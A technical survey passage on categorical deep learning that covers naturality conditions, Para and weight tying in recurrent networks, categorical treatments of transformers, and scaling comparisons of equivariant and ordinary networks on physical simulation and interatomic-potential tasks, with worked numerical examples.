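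One example is a machine with states 0, 1, 2 and 3. Input 1 moves it to the next state (and from 3 back to 0), input 0 leaves it where it is, and the output indicates whether the new state is odd. The coalgebra homomorphism sends each state to the complete input-output behaviour that starts there. Its two equations require the outputs to agree and the next states to correspond. It sends states 0 and 2 to the same behaviour, since they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. This is a limitation for anyone who wants to know how a network works inside, because the homomorphism identifies behaviours but discards how the machine stores them.

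*Coalgebras for categorical deep learning* (2026) builds on the position paper by using coalgebras to generalise equivariance, and proves an approximation theorem for the resulting maps.

### Several kinds of data

When data come in several kinds, the designer can use a category with one object for each kind and one arrow for each permitted map between them. A functor X assigns to each object a the inputs of that kind, X(a), and to each arrow u from a to b a function X(u) that carries out the map. A second functor Y does the same for the outputs. A layer is then a family of functions, with F_a for each object a, that satisfies the naturality condition for every arrow:

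Y(u) ∘ F_a = F_b ∘ X(u)

The symbol ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. Naturality requires that applying the layer and then the map give the same result as applying the map and then the layer. When the category is a group, this condition is equivariance.

In a small example, the two objects are the set of two-pixel images and the set of one-pixel images, and an arrow from the first to the second averages the two pixels. Doubling every pixel satisfies the condition. The image (2, 6) doubles to (4, 12), whose average is 8, and averaging first gives 4, which also doubles to 8. Squaring every pixel does not satisfy it, since (2, 6) becomes (4, 36), whose average is 20, while averaging first gives 4, whose square is 16.

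Matching coefficients gives all the linear solutions. If the layer for two pixels has rows (p, q) and (r, t), and the layer for one pixel multiplies by c, then p + r = c and q + t = c, which leaves three of the five weights free. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) satisfies these equations with c = 3 but fails the swap condition, so the two structures allow different layers. For example, this matrix sends (2, 5) to (11, 10), whose average, 10.5, is 3 times the average of 2 and 5.

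Arrows without inverses restrict which nonlinear functions a network can use. ReLU, the most common one in practice, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to (−2, 4) gives (0, 4), whose average is 2, but averaging first gives 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (Maruyama, 2025) uses gates instead. A gate multiplies all the data at an object by a number computed from something that the arrows preserve. In the pixel example, it could scale the whole image by a function of its average brightness, which shrinking does not change.

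Inverses also let a designer build a layer at one place and copy it to others. In the groupoid networks of Ibort and colleagues, a nonlinear function chosen at one point determines the functions at all the points connected to it. The construction carries data back to the first point, applies the function there and returns the result. An averaging arrow has no inverse, so the designer has to make the layers at both ends agree.

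### From relabelled graphs to general categories

*Natural Graph Networks* (de Haan, Cohen and Welling, 2020) treated layers as natural transformations before the position paper appeared. It used a category whose objects are graphs and whose arrows are relabellings of their nodes. All these arrows are invertible, but having many objects already gives a network more freedom than a single group would. The network can use entirely separate weights for two graphs that are not relabelled copies of each other.

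To keep the computation manageable, de Haan and colleagues apply the condition locally, so that two links share weights when their neighbourhoods match. Social networks are so irregular that few neighbourhoods match and few weights are shared. The model then has trouble learning anything that generalises. To solve this, they compute the message along each link with a small graph network that takes the neighbourhood as input. That network is equivariant to relabelling, so the messages satisfy the condition without the need to solve it for each link.

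De Haan and colleagues tested the version with solved constraints on handwritten digits projected onto an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. It classified 98.82 per cent correctly, against 96.17 per cent for a conventional graph network with six times as many channels. Applying random symmetries of the icosahedron to the digits changed neither figure, as exact equivariance requires. On seven standard sets of graphs, the version with computed messages ranked first once, second four times, fifth once and eleventh once among the published methods compared, so the looser condition is competitive but not better everywhere.

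Maruyama drops the requirement that arrows be invertible. The framework covers monoids for updates in time, partially ordered sets (posets) for hierarchies, and lattices for logical entailment, as well as groups and graphs. For each arrow that ends at an object, its basic linear layer, the category convolution, transports the data along the arrow and multiplies them by that arrow's weights. It then adds up the results. When the arrows are the shifts of a ring, this is ordinary convolution.

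### Graphs and sheaves in one framework

*Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, also by Maruyama, works out a narrower case in detail. It turns a graph into a poset of its nodes and links, with each node below the links it belongs to. A sheaf gives each node and link a space of data. It also has a linear map, called a restriction, from each link's space to the space of each of its end nodes.

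Restriction maps can record direction, as in a network of pipes that meet at junctions. Each pipe carries a flow, and the restriction map multiplies that flow by 1 at the end where water leaves the pipe and by −1 at the end where it enters. A junction that receives 5 units from one pipe and sends 3 into another adds 5 and −3 to get a net inflow of 2. If every restriction map were the identity, as in an ordinary graph network, the sum would be 8 and the direction of flow would be lost.

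The paper characterises every linear layer that respects the symmetries of the poset. Two ordered pairs of nodes must share a weight only if some symmetry of the graph carries one pair to the other. On a ring of six nodes, adding reflections to the shifts cuts the number of free weights from six to four, one for each distance. A graph of ten nodes with no symmetry has 100 free weights, one for each ordered pair, so no weights are shared. Standard graph networks use just two weights, one for the node itself and one for all its neighbours. Their layers are equivariant, but symmetry doesn't require this much sharing. The designer adds it, as with the small filters of convolutional networks.

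Standard graph networks also have limits that more weights would not remove. Each layer passes information one step along the links, so on a ring of ten nodes, a network with fewer than five layers cannot copy a value to the opposite side. When a node receives only the sum of its neighbours' data, the information about which neighbour contributed what is lost. Maruyama's remedy is to give every node a separate slot for the data from each source node, so memory at each node grows with the size of the graph.

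The equivariance in this unified framework still comes from a group. The order determines which nodes and links exchange information, and the restriction maps shape what they exchange. But according to the appendix, the weight constraints come from the invertible symmetries of the poset. The paper has no experiments of its own, so it does not test whether arrows without inverses help.

### Experiments with a mixed structure

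Maruyama tested such a structure on a public dataset from smartphone motion sensors. Each example contains 128 readings from a three-axis accelerometer and a three-axis gyroscope, and the task is to tell which of six activities the person was doing. The category combines a group of time shifts and changes in each sensor's gain with a poset that runs from the axes to each sensor and then to the two sensors together. At test time, Maruyama shifted the readings by up to 18 steps, multiplied them by factors between 0.7 and 1.4, and rotated them at random.

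*Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition* (Maruyama, 2025) computes fixed features and trains only a linear classifier on them. The results below are averages over five sets of random changes.

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| raw readings | 0.177 |
| built from the group only | 0.441 |
| built from the hierarchy only | 0.590 |
| built from both | 0.642 |

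The hierarchy appears to help more than the group, but the comparison does not isolate the hierarchy's effect. The arrow from the axes to the sensor computes the magnitude √(x² + y² + z²), which rotation does not change. The "hierarchy only" features also use a Fourier transform to discard time shifts. Their advantage over the group features is therefore mainly rotation invariance, which is bound to help on rotated data. Rotation invariance is itself a group symmetry, but Maruyama left it out of the group.

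The same problem affects *Learning with Category-Equivariant Architectures for Human Activity Recognition* (Maruyama, 2025), which trains whole networks. An ordinary convolutional network scored 0.175, close to the 0.167 expected from guessing among six activities. A network whose convolutions wrap round in time scored 0.440, and the full design scored 0.726. Maruyama then removed components one at a time and measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages over the activities. It fell by 0.22 without the magnitude step, by 0.18 with separate filters for the axes, and by 0.10 without the wrap-round. Maruyama lists the sensor hierarchy among the largest contributors, but none of these tests removes it alone.

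The hierarchy still constrains the linear layers exactly. One arrow sends an accelerometer reading x to the combined reading (x, 0). Suppose the combined layer sends (x, 0) to (Ax, Cx), where A and C are blocks of its weight matrix. This must match the result of processing the accelerometer reading first and then including it, which has a second entry of zero, so C must be zero. In the same way, the gyroscope's arrow forces the other off-diagonal block to be zero. These inclusions set weights to zero, rather than making them equal as group symmetries did. The zeros are interpretable because they mean that neither sensor affects the other's features until a later step averages them.

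### Choosing among the structures

A builder chooses by asking what is true of the data and which operations the network has to respect.

| What is true of the task | Structure | What the condition fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| every change can be undone and applies to every input | group | which weights are equal | their values |
| the data are built from smaller pieces | endofunctor algebra | one rule for every step | the rule and the starting value |
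| inputs keep arriving and each needs an answer | coalgebra | one rule for every moment | the rule and the states |
| one-way maps link several kinds of data | category with several objects | agreement between layers along every map | the weights that satisfy all the conditions |

The choice depends on the question as well as the data. A list of purchases needs a fold if the order matters, and a permutation-invariant network if only the contents matter. For graphs, *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* recommends standard graph networks when a task needs only local sums, and sheaves or labelled slots when it depends on orientation or long-range interactions. Each extra arrow adds a condition, which can do lasting damage if it is false, and none of these theories can establish whether a proposed arrow is true of the task.

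### The cost of a wrong structure

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, a 2022 paper, describes the simplest failure. The point (a, a) should be labeled orange and the point (−a, −a) blue. A half turn swaps the two points, so a network that is invariant to half turns must give them the same label, no matter how much data or how many weights it has.

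Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculated how much this harms performance. They distinguish three cases, which can all occur in the same task. If you rotate handwritten digits by a half turn, a 0 remains a 0, so the symmetry is correct for that digit. A 6 becomes a 9, so the symmetry is incorrect. A 4 becomes a shape that does not occur in the data, a case they call extrinsic.

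Building an incorrect symmetry into a network sets a minimum error. The network must give the same answer for all the inputs that the symmetry connects, so at best it chooses their most common label and gets the rest wrong. In one example, two connected inputs have different labels and occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, so every invariant network errs at least 30 per cent of the time. If 6s and 9s each made up a tenth of a set of digits, and each 6 were exactly an upside-down 9, the minimum error would be 10 per cent. For numerical predictions, the minimum depends on how much the correct answer varies among connected inputs. A builder can estimate the minimum before training because it depends only on the labels and on how common each input is. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends the analysis to whether a network's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

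Extrinsic symmetry is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work found it could improve performance, but they prove that it can also harm performance.

These theorems concern groups, but the argument needs only an architecture that forces different inputs to share an output. A fold that carries only the mean must give [9, 2, 4] and [9, 3] the same output. If it must predict their means, 5 and 6, and both lists are equally common, its lowest possible mean squared error is 0.25, which it reaches by answering 5.5 for both.

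Experiments also show that the choice matters. De Haan and colleagues report that their icosahedral network was equivariant to reflections as well as rotations, and that this harmed its performance on digits. In one run of Maruyama's sensor network, the F1 score was 0.97 for walking but 0.36 for sitting, 0.56 for lying down and 0.65 for standing. Maruyama attributes the low scores to rotation invariance, which hides the direction of gravity. The test also hides that direction by rotating the readings at random, so an unconstrained network would have trouble too. If people always wore the phone the same way, the direction would be informative, but this network still could not use it.

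Real data are often only approximately symmetric. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) names noisy or biased measurements as causes, and warns that strict equivariance can then worsen both training and predictions. The most common alternative is data augmentation, training an ordinary network on transformed copies of the examples. Other methods loosen the equivariance constraint, and *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* presents one that learns from the data how much to loosen it in each layer. According to *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025), relaxed networks appear to perform slightly better than strict ones.

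Some methods relax the equivariance constraint only during training. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) does this by adding positional information to the network's input, and its networks match or beat strictly equivariant ones while remaining equivariant in use. This makes a correct symmetry easier to train with, but it can't make up for an incorrect one, because the finished network is strictly equivariant again and has the same lower bound on its error. A network that stays relaxed after training can get below that bound, but its architecture no longer guarantees the symmetry.

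## Assembling a whole network with parameters and tied weights

The weight equations for the two-pixel layers came from matching coefficients, which works only when the layer is linear. Gavranović and colleagues call this restriction a major issue for the first half of their paper. A network made only of linear layers gains nothing from depth because it is equivalent to a single linear layer, just as multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6. Nonlinear functions between the layers prevent this. The cell of a recurrent network usually mixes linear and nonlinear steps, so a theory of linear layers cannot specify even one such cell.

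The commuting squares also don't represent weights as variables. In f(g·x) = g·f(x), f is a single function with fixed weights, but training has to vary them. In libraries such as JAX, programmers often pass the weights to the network as an extra input. Gavranović and colleagues build this input into the arrows of the category.

### Arrows with parameters

Categorical deep learning uses an established construction called Para. Its objects are still sets of possible data. An arrow from A to B is a pair (P, f), where P is a set of parameters and f is a function from P × A to B.

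For the unit that can compute either AND or OR, f sends the inputs x₁ and x₂ to σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c), so P consists of all triples (w₁, w₂, c). One triple gives AND and another gives OR. So an arrow in Para is an architecture, and choosing an element of P gives one learned function. The function f doesn't have to be linear.

Suppose that (P, f) goes from A to B and (Q, g) goes from B to C. Their composite has the parameter set Q × P and computes g(q, f(p, a)). Composition therefore keeps a separate set of parameters for each layer. A layer with 784 weights followed by one with 100 gives a network with 884. An ordinary function such as ReLU is an arrow whose parameter set has a single element, so it adds no weights.

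With three layers, the parameters can be grouped as ((r, q), p) or as (r, (q, p)), depending on which two layers the designer composes first. Both groupings contain the same information. Crescenzi therefore defines Para as a bicategory, a structure in which composition is associative only up to such regrouping. Gavranović and colleagues treat the two groupings as identical to simplify their proofs.

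### Tying weights by copying

Para also has arrows between arrows, called 2-morphisms, which change the parameters of a network. A 2-morphism from (P, f) to (P′, f′) is a function r from P′ to P such that f′(p′, a) = f(r(p′), a). The function r goes from the new parameters to the old ones because the new network computes the old network's weights from its own.

Weight tying is the case where r copies a parameter, p ↦ (p, p). For example, the network p·(q·x) has two layers that each multiply by one weight. At p = q = 3 and x = 2, the gradient is qx = 6 with respect to p and px = 6 with respect to q. Copying turns the network into p²x, whose derivative with respect to p is 2px = 12. This is the sum of the two separate gradients because a change in p now affects both layers.

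Giving two weights the same starting value does not tie them. In p·(q·x + 1), the same numbers give a gradient of 7 for p and 6 for q, so the first training step would make the weights unequal. Copying one weight into both positions leaves only one to train, with a gradient of 7 + 6 = 13. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), a thesis in the same framework, lists this formal account of weight tying among its new contributions.

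The solutions of symmetry constraints fit the same definition. An unconstrained layer on two pixels has four weights, and (a, b) ↦ (a, b, b, a) is a 2-morphism from it to the layer that treats both pixels alike. But Para allows any function r, including p ↦ (p, 2p), which turns p·(q·x) into 2p²x. Para can therefore express any way of tying weights, without providing a reason to prefer one. For recurrent networks, the structure of lists provides that reason.

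### A recurrent network from one cell

The list endofunctor 1 + A × − needs a rule called a strength before it can act on arrows with parameters. The strength turns (p, (a, x)) into (a, (p, x)), which puts the parameters p next to x, the result for the rest of the list. With it, 1 + A × − becomes an endofunctor on Para, written Para(1 + A × −).

An algebra for Para(1 + A × −) consists of a set S of states and a parametric map from 1 + A × S to S. This map splits into two parts:

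- cell₀(p) is the starting state.
- cell₁(p, a, s) is the new state, computed from the weights p, an item a and the old state s.

This is the cell of a recurrent network. Gavranović and colleagues note one difference from the usual definition, which does not let the starting state depend on the weights. Applying the cell along a list gives a fold with parameters:

- f(p, Nil) = cell₀(p)
- f(p, Cons(a, t)) = cell₁(p, a, f(p, t))

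The same p appears at every step, so a longer list needs no more weights. For example, let the starting state be 0 and cell₁ compute ReLU(wa + us), with two weights, w and u. With w = 1 and u = 0.5, this reproduces the earlier fold of [4, 2, 6], with states 6, 5 and 6.5, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. Changing u to −1 gives the states 6, then ReLU(2 − 6) = 0, then 4.

Training works as in the smaller example. At u = 0.5, the three uses of u, in the order the cell runs, contribute gradients of 0, 3 and 5. The gradient of the tied weight is their sum, 8.

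The square for this network shows where the copying comes from. Each side below carries a label with the parameters it needs.

```
  1 + A × List(A)  ── fold the tail: P ──▶  1 + A × S
         │                                      │
   build the list:                        apply the cell:
         none                                   P
         ▼                                      ▼
      List(A)  ───── fold the list: P ────▶     S
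```

Going right and then down uses two parameters, one to fold the tail and one to apply the cell, while going down and then right uses only one. Their parameter sets differ, so the two routes cannot be equal as arrows of Para. They agree once a copy map supplies both parameters from one. A square commutes laxly when a 2-morphism connects its two routes in one direction.

Other endofunctors give other cells in the same way.

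| Endofunctor | Cell | Resulting network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + A × − | P → S and P × A × S → S | reads a list and returns a state |
| A + (−)² | P × A → S and P × S × S → S | reads a tree and returns a state |
| O × − | P × S → O × S | generates an endless stream |
| I → O × − | P × S × I → O × S | answers each input as it arrives |
| O × (I → −) | P × S → O and P × S × I → S | as above, but the output ignores the current input |

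The tree network is usually called a recursive network. For a parsed sentence of 20 words, it applies the joining cell 19 times with the same weights. Gavranović and colleagues print the types of this cell as P → S and P × A × S² → S, but those types are for trees with labels on the branching points instead of the leaves. Their code for the unrolled network uses the correct types. The fourth row is the full recurrent network, which they describe as a learnable Mealy machine, an automaton whose rule is learned in training.

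### How two weights can determine every output

The stream network is simple enough to solve by hand when its cell is linear. The state is a single number x. The cell outputs w_o·x and replaces the state with w_n·x, where w_o is the output weight and w_n is the state weight. If w_o = 2, w_n = 0.5 and the starting state is 1, the states are 1, 0.5, 0.25, ... and the stream is 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, ...

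A linear map from one number to an infinite stream could have a separate weight for every output. The homomorphism condition determines all of these weights from w_n and w_o, because the output after k steps must be w_nᵏ·w_o times the starting state. The weights are therefore tied through powers of w_n rather than being identical copies.

Anyone can see from this network's two weights that each output is half the one before. The structure guarantees only that the ratio between successive outputs is constant, and w_n sets that ratio. With w_n = 2, the same architecture produces 2, 4, 8, 16, and the outputs keep growing without limit. In a nonlinear cell with thousands of weights, the structure still guarantees that every step follows the same rule, but a person can no longer see from the weights what that rule does.

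### Lax algebras and what the theorem proves

An algebra for a monad has to satisfy two laws, and parameters get in the way of both. Consider a quantity that is multiplied by p at every time step, so that n steps turn x into pⁿx. The monad is N × −, where N is the set of whole numbers with addition. Its laws require that zero steps change nothing, and that n steps followed by m steps have the same effect as m + n steps. Both hold for any fixed p. In Para, however, the parameters on the two sides do not match:

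- Doing nothing needs no parameter, while p⁰x has a parameter that makes no difference.
- Running the process twice gives pᵐ(qⁿx), with two parameters, while running it once for m + n steps gives pᵐ⁺ⁿx, with one.

A lax algebra replaces each of these equalities with a 2-morphism. For zero steps, the 2-morphism deletes the parameter. For two runs, it produces both p and q from a single parameter. If each run lasts one step, the two-run case is again the network p·(q·x).

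In Theorem G.10 of the position paper, Gavranović and colleagues prove that, for every monad with a strength, the delete and copy maps of a lax algebra make its parameter object a comonoid. Copying a parameter and deleting either copy must then return the original, and copying one of the two copies again must give the same three parameters whichever one is chosen. The map p ↦ (p, 2p) fails because deleting the first copy leaves 2p. For ordinary sets, only the plain copy p ↦ (p, p) satisfies these laws, so an ordinary network that is a lax algebra must use the same weights at every step.

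The theorem provides a formal criterion for correct weight tying, as promised in the paper, but its scope is narrow. A stack of fifty layers with separate weights is also a valid arrow in Para, and the theorem does not require those weights to be tied, so designers still have to decide whether a task calls for one repeated rule or many different ones.

*Categorification of Chemical Reactions* (2026) applies the framework to models of molecules and uses lax algebras only for this copy-and-delete structure. Nye extends the same pattern to logic, using a monad that builds formulas from variables. The monad's unit turns a variable into a one-symbol formula, and its multiplication substitutes formulas into other formulas. Logical and geometric networks are then both algebras for monads in Para.

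### The open conjecture

Theorem G.10 concerns monads, but the recurrent cell came from an endofunctor. Without parameters, a standard way to turn an endofunctor into a monad is to iterate it until further iterations add nothing, which gives a free monad with the same algebras. For 1 + A × −, the free monad sends a set Z to lists of items that may end in an element of Z instead of the empty list, as if the rest of the list had already been processed.

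Conjecture G.12 proposes that this also works with parameters. A lax algebra for Para(F) consists of a state set and a cell. Iterating the cell and equipping its parameters with copy and delete maps would turn this algebra into a lax algebra for the free monad. This construction would give an equivalence of categories, so single cells and fully unrolled networks would carry the same information. The conjecture assumes that F has a strength and that its iteration stabilizes.

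The conjecture still appears to be open. The recurrent and recursive networks do not depend on it, since Gavranović and colleagues unroll each one explicitly and, for the list network, check that the copy map makes the two routes agree. Their main text also describes all such networks as lax algebras for free parametric monads, but this general description still lacks a proof.

### Transformers

The theory so far covers transformers only partly. A transformer represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. Its attention step multiplies that list by three weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value for each token. It then compares a token's query with every key to get scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output for that token is the weighted average of the values. For example, if the scores are 0 and 1.1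 (the natural logarithm of 3), the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, and the weighted average of the values 4 and 8 is 7.

O'Neill (2025), in *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor*, describes the query, key and value maps as one arrow in a version of Para for linear maps, and treats stacked layers as a free monad. The account deliberately leaves out softmax and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers between steps. This is a large omission, because the three linear maps process each token separately, and tokens exchange information only when the network compares queries with keys and averages the values. O'Neill can easily show that the linear part is equivariant to reordering the tokens, because no token affects any other there.

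The stacking result has the same difficulty. The linear part produces a query, a key and a value for each token, but the next layer takes a single list of numbers per token. The account omits the attention average, which turns one into the other. O'Neill also combines parameters with inputs through a tensor product, which suits linear maps but rules out copying parameters, the operation that ties the weights of a recurrent network.

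*On the Anatomy of Attention* (Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, which includes the nonlinear steps. It draws each architecture as a diagram in which some boxes are placeholders for any function that a network could learn. A rewrite rule allows a placeholder to be replaced with a more specific arrangement of boxes. Using this rule, the paper derives the transformer from the attention mechanism that preceded it, and then derives the linear transformer, which needs less computation. Each derivation starts from an existing design, whereas the derivation of convolution starts from a property of the data.

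Khatri and colleagues also identified components that recur across attention mechanisms and combined up to five of them in every possible way. After removing redundant versions, they had 14 distinct mechanisms, including classic and linear attention. On a representative task, the choice among them did not seem to affect performance. If that holds more widely, the exact layout of attention matters less for performance than a theory of architectures would suggest. Khatri and colleagues did not test whether some of the mechanisms are easier to understand.

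### Working software

*Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* has the most complete treatment of a current model. In it, Abbott and Zardini define Para over arrays of numbers and implement it in two packages, pyncd for Python and tsncd for TypeScript. They focus mainly on broadcasting, which extends an operation on one list to a larger array. For example, applying softmax to a table could make either each row or each column sum to 1, and standard notation often doesn't specify which. Their system records which axes each operation acts on and which it repeats over.

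An engineer writes attention as a chain of four components: a multiplication of queries and keys, softmax, a mask that hides later tokens, and a multiplication by the values. The software matches the array sizes where components meet and lists the sizes that remain free. Once the engineer sets those, the software can compile the description into a PyTorch module. Abbott and Zardini demonstrate this on a transformer. They also describe and draw all of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, including its softmax operations and its mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks.

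The description can be used to reason about some of a network's behaviour. For example, Abbott and Zardini prove that convolution is equivariant to shifts by sliding a shift through the diagram from one side to the other. But they separate the study of architectures from the "black-box" behaviour of trained models, which they regard as emergent. Their diagram of DeepSeek-V3 specifies every operation but not the trained values. They leave to future work the algebraic derivation of gradients and the automatic generation of efficient code for graphics cards.

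Another system, catgrad, already handles gradients. *CATGRAD* (Wilson, 2024) represents a model as a diagram and uses a functor to map it to an optic, which pairs a forward computation with a backward one that carries changes back to the weights. Its compiler produces training code that runs without a deep learning library. The current version does this by rewriting the model's symbolic expression before the program runs. Hellas' *Visualising LLMs with Open Hypergraphs and Catgrad* uses catgrad to draw every operation in the language model Qwen.

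*TensorType* (Gavranović, 2026) starts from the data instead. Existing libraries store numbers in rectangular arrays, so researchers have to flatten proofs or algebraic expressions into sequences and lose some of their structure. TensorType, written in the programming language Idris 2, allows arrays shaped like trees. If a program refers to a branch that a given tree doesn't have, the compiler rejects the program before it runs. Unlike the theorems about ideal functions, this guarantee applies to the program itself, but it covers the shape of the data and not what the network learns from them. Gavranović acknowledges that practical implementations of categorical deep learning remain confined to TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX.

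### New architectures or new descriptions

Gavranović and colleagues expect the theory of Para to inform the design of new architectures, but so far it has mostly described existing ones. Recurrent and recursive networks are decades old, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen were designed without the theory. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* calls its chapter on architectures mainly a survey with a unified framing, though the thesis expresses more confidence in category theory's usefulness there than anywhere else.

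Other parts of category theory have produced new designs. The natural graph networks of de Haan and colleagues and Maruyama's networks for motion sensors both came from the naturality condition for categories with several objects. The 14 attention mechanisms came from systematic recombination of known parts. *Unifying Attention and Diffusion with Kan Extension Transformers* (Mahadevan, 2026), a tutorial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposed another design, the Kan extension transformer, named after a standard way to extend a functor.

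The company Symbolica may have gone further in private. Its *Neural + Symbolic* describes a research programme built on a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" for writing programs. In *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (February 2026), Symbolica reported a score of 85.28 per cent on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, using a 350-line Python agent that runs on Anthropic's language model Opus 4.6. The score is evidence that the agent is well designed, but it does not test the categorical architecture, which the agent doesn't use.

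## Training networks with built-in structure and comparing them with ordinary ones

Engineers choose architectures mainly for accuracy, speed and training cost. Built-in structure has to compete on all three, or engineers will leave it out of their products and its guarantees will be of no use. The clearest evidence on whether it can compete comes from physical problems, where the laws of motion are the same whichever way a scene faces. Researchers therefore know that the symmetry is correct when they train an equivariant network and an ordinary one on the same task.

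### Equivariance at matched compute

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of transformer to predict how rigid objects fall and collide. Each simulated scene contains three to ten objects, with surfaces made of about 5,500 triangles in total. The network receives the scene at two moments and predicts the position of every triangle corner at a third. One network was a standard transformer, and the other was the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. Gravity would break the rotation symmetry, so the researchers included its direction in the input and rotated it with the scene.

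They varied the training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and tried several model sizes at each budget, with enough data that no example had to repeat. For a budget of C operations, they estimated the lowest achievable error as

- 1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard transformer
- 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one

At C = 10¹⁸, these formulas give errors of about 15 millionths for the standard transformer and 8 millionths for the equivariant network. The equivariant network had roughly half the error across the whole range. The two exponents differ by less than their uncertainty, so there is no clear sign that the standard transformer catches up with more compute. By the first formula, halving its error takes about 13 times as much compute.

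Much of that saving may disappear in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but their equivariant network used many small operations that left graphics cards idle at times. Two models with the same theoretical count could differ as much as tenfold in training time. Better software might close this gap, though standard transformers may also be easier to optimise.

In a second set of experiments, they fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct examples. With few examples, the equivariant network was far more accurate than the standard transformer. When trained with data augmentation, which applied new random transformations on each pass, the transformer matched the equivariant network after thousands of passes. When there were enough examples that the network saw each one only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant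 network kept its lead.

These results cover one task and two architectures. The largest training run used about a millionth of the compute used to train the largest language models at the time.

### Does the advantage grow with scale?

The two error curves of Brehmer and colleagues run almost parallel, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found curves that diverge. Their networks learned interatomic potentials, functions that take the positions of atoms and return their energy and the forces on them. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate values but are slow, and a trained network can approximate them much faster. They trained four kinds of network at many sizes on 34 million molecular structures, using each structure once.

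| Network | How it represents direction | Compute exponent | Error removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain message passing | relative positions, with no rotation constraint | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | more detailed directional features that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

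The last column follows from the exponents. For eSEN, a tenfold increase in budget multiplies the error by 10^−0.403, or about 0.4. If these trends continue, the gap widens with every increase in budget. The exponents rose in the same way when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware, so inefficient use of graphics cards does not cancel the advantage.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave models to learn symmetries from data, especially at scale. But the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC uses only quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, yet it improves faster with compute than EGNN, whose vectors rotate with the input. GemNet-OC's messages combine information from four atoms at once, which may matter more than how it handles rotation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also varied the detail of the directional features within eSEN, and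 the more detailed versions had better scaling exponents. Every version of eSEN is equivariant, so this is evidence for richer features, not for equivariance itself.

Tuning can also distort comparisons like these. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a particle physics paper, reports that the best learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per weight update) change with the training budget. It warns that reusing the settings from one budget at others can mix the effect of this change with a real scaling trend. Brehmer and colleagues used one batch size throughout. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh adjusted the learning rate for wider networks but kept the batch size and depth fixed, and they took eSEN's settings from earlier papers.

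The choice of training data matters about as much as the architecture. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) trained an invariant, an equivariant and an unconstrained potential on up to 1.16 million structures, selected in ten ways. Within each architecture, the exponent for data varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 with the selection method, compared with a factor of about 2.4 across the four networks of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. A scaling exponent therefore depends on the data and test set as well as the architecture. Keane and colleagues also found exceptions to the usual expectation that equivariance helps most when data are scarce. The equivariant model, MACE, normally beat the invariant one, M3GNet, but did worse with 10,000 structures under two of the selection methods.

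### Teaching a symmetry instead of building it in

Developers can train an ordinary network to respect a symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried this by penalizing errors on five randomly rotated copies of each example. The network made somewhat better use of the data, but each training step took six times as much compute. The compute exponent stayed the same, so for a given amount of compute the network did worse than without the penalty.

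They also trained on 1 per cent of their data for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the plain network eventually overfitted, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. Augmenting the data with random rotations prevented this and restored the earlier exponent of about 0.14. The gap to eSEN still grew with compute, whereas in the experiment with rigid objects, augmentation closed the gap on small datasets.

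Another way of teaching the symmetry has worked better. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes TransIP, a standard transformer with an additional training objective that encourages its internal representation to change consistently when the input is rotated. TransIP improved more with scale than the same kind of model trained with data augmentation. This result is compatible with Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's, because their penalty acted on the network's outputs rather than its internal representation.

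How hard it is to teach a network a symmetry depends on how many transformed examples it needs. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimated this number for rotations by assuming that a potential can change appreciably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström, a tenth of a typical bond length or less. If an atom is 4 ångströms from the centre of its neighbourhood, its possible positions after rotation form a sphere with an area of 4π × 4² ≈ 201 square ångströms. Dividing this area into patches of 0.1 × 0.1 ångström gives about 20,000 orientations.

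| Symmetry | Transformed copies needed |
|---|---|
| mirror inversion | 2 |
| rotation | about 20,000 |
| translation, in a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
| reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

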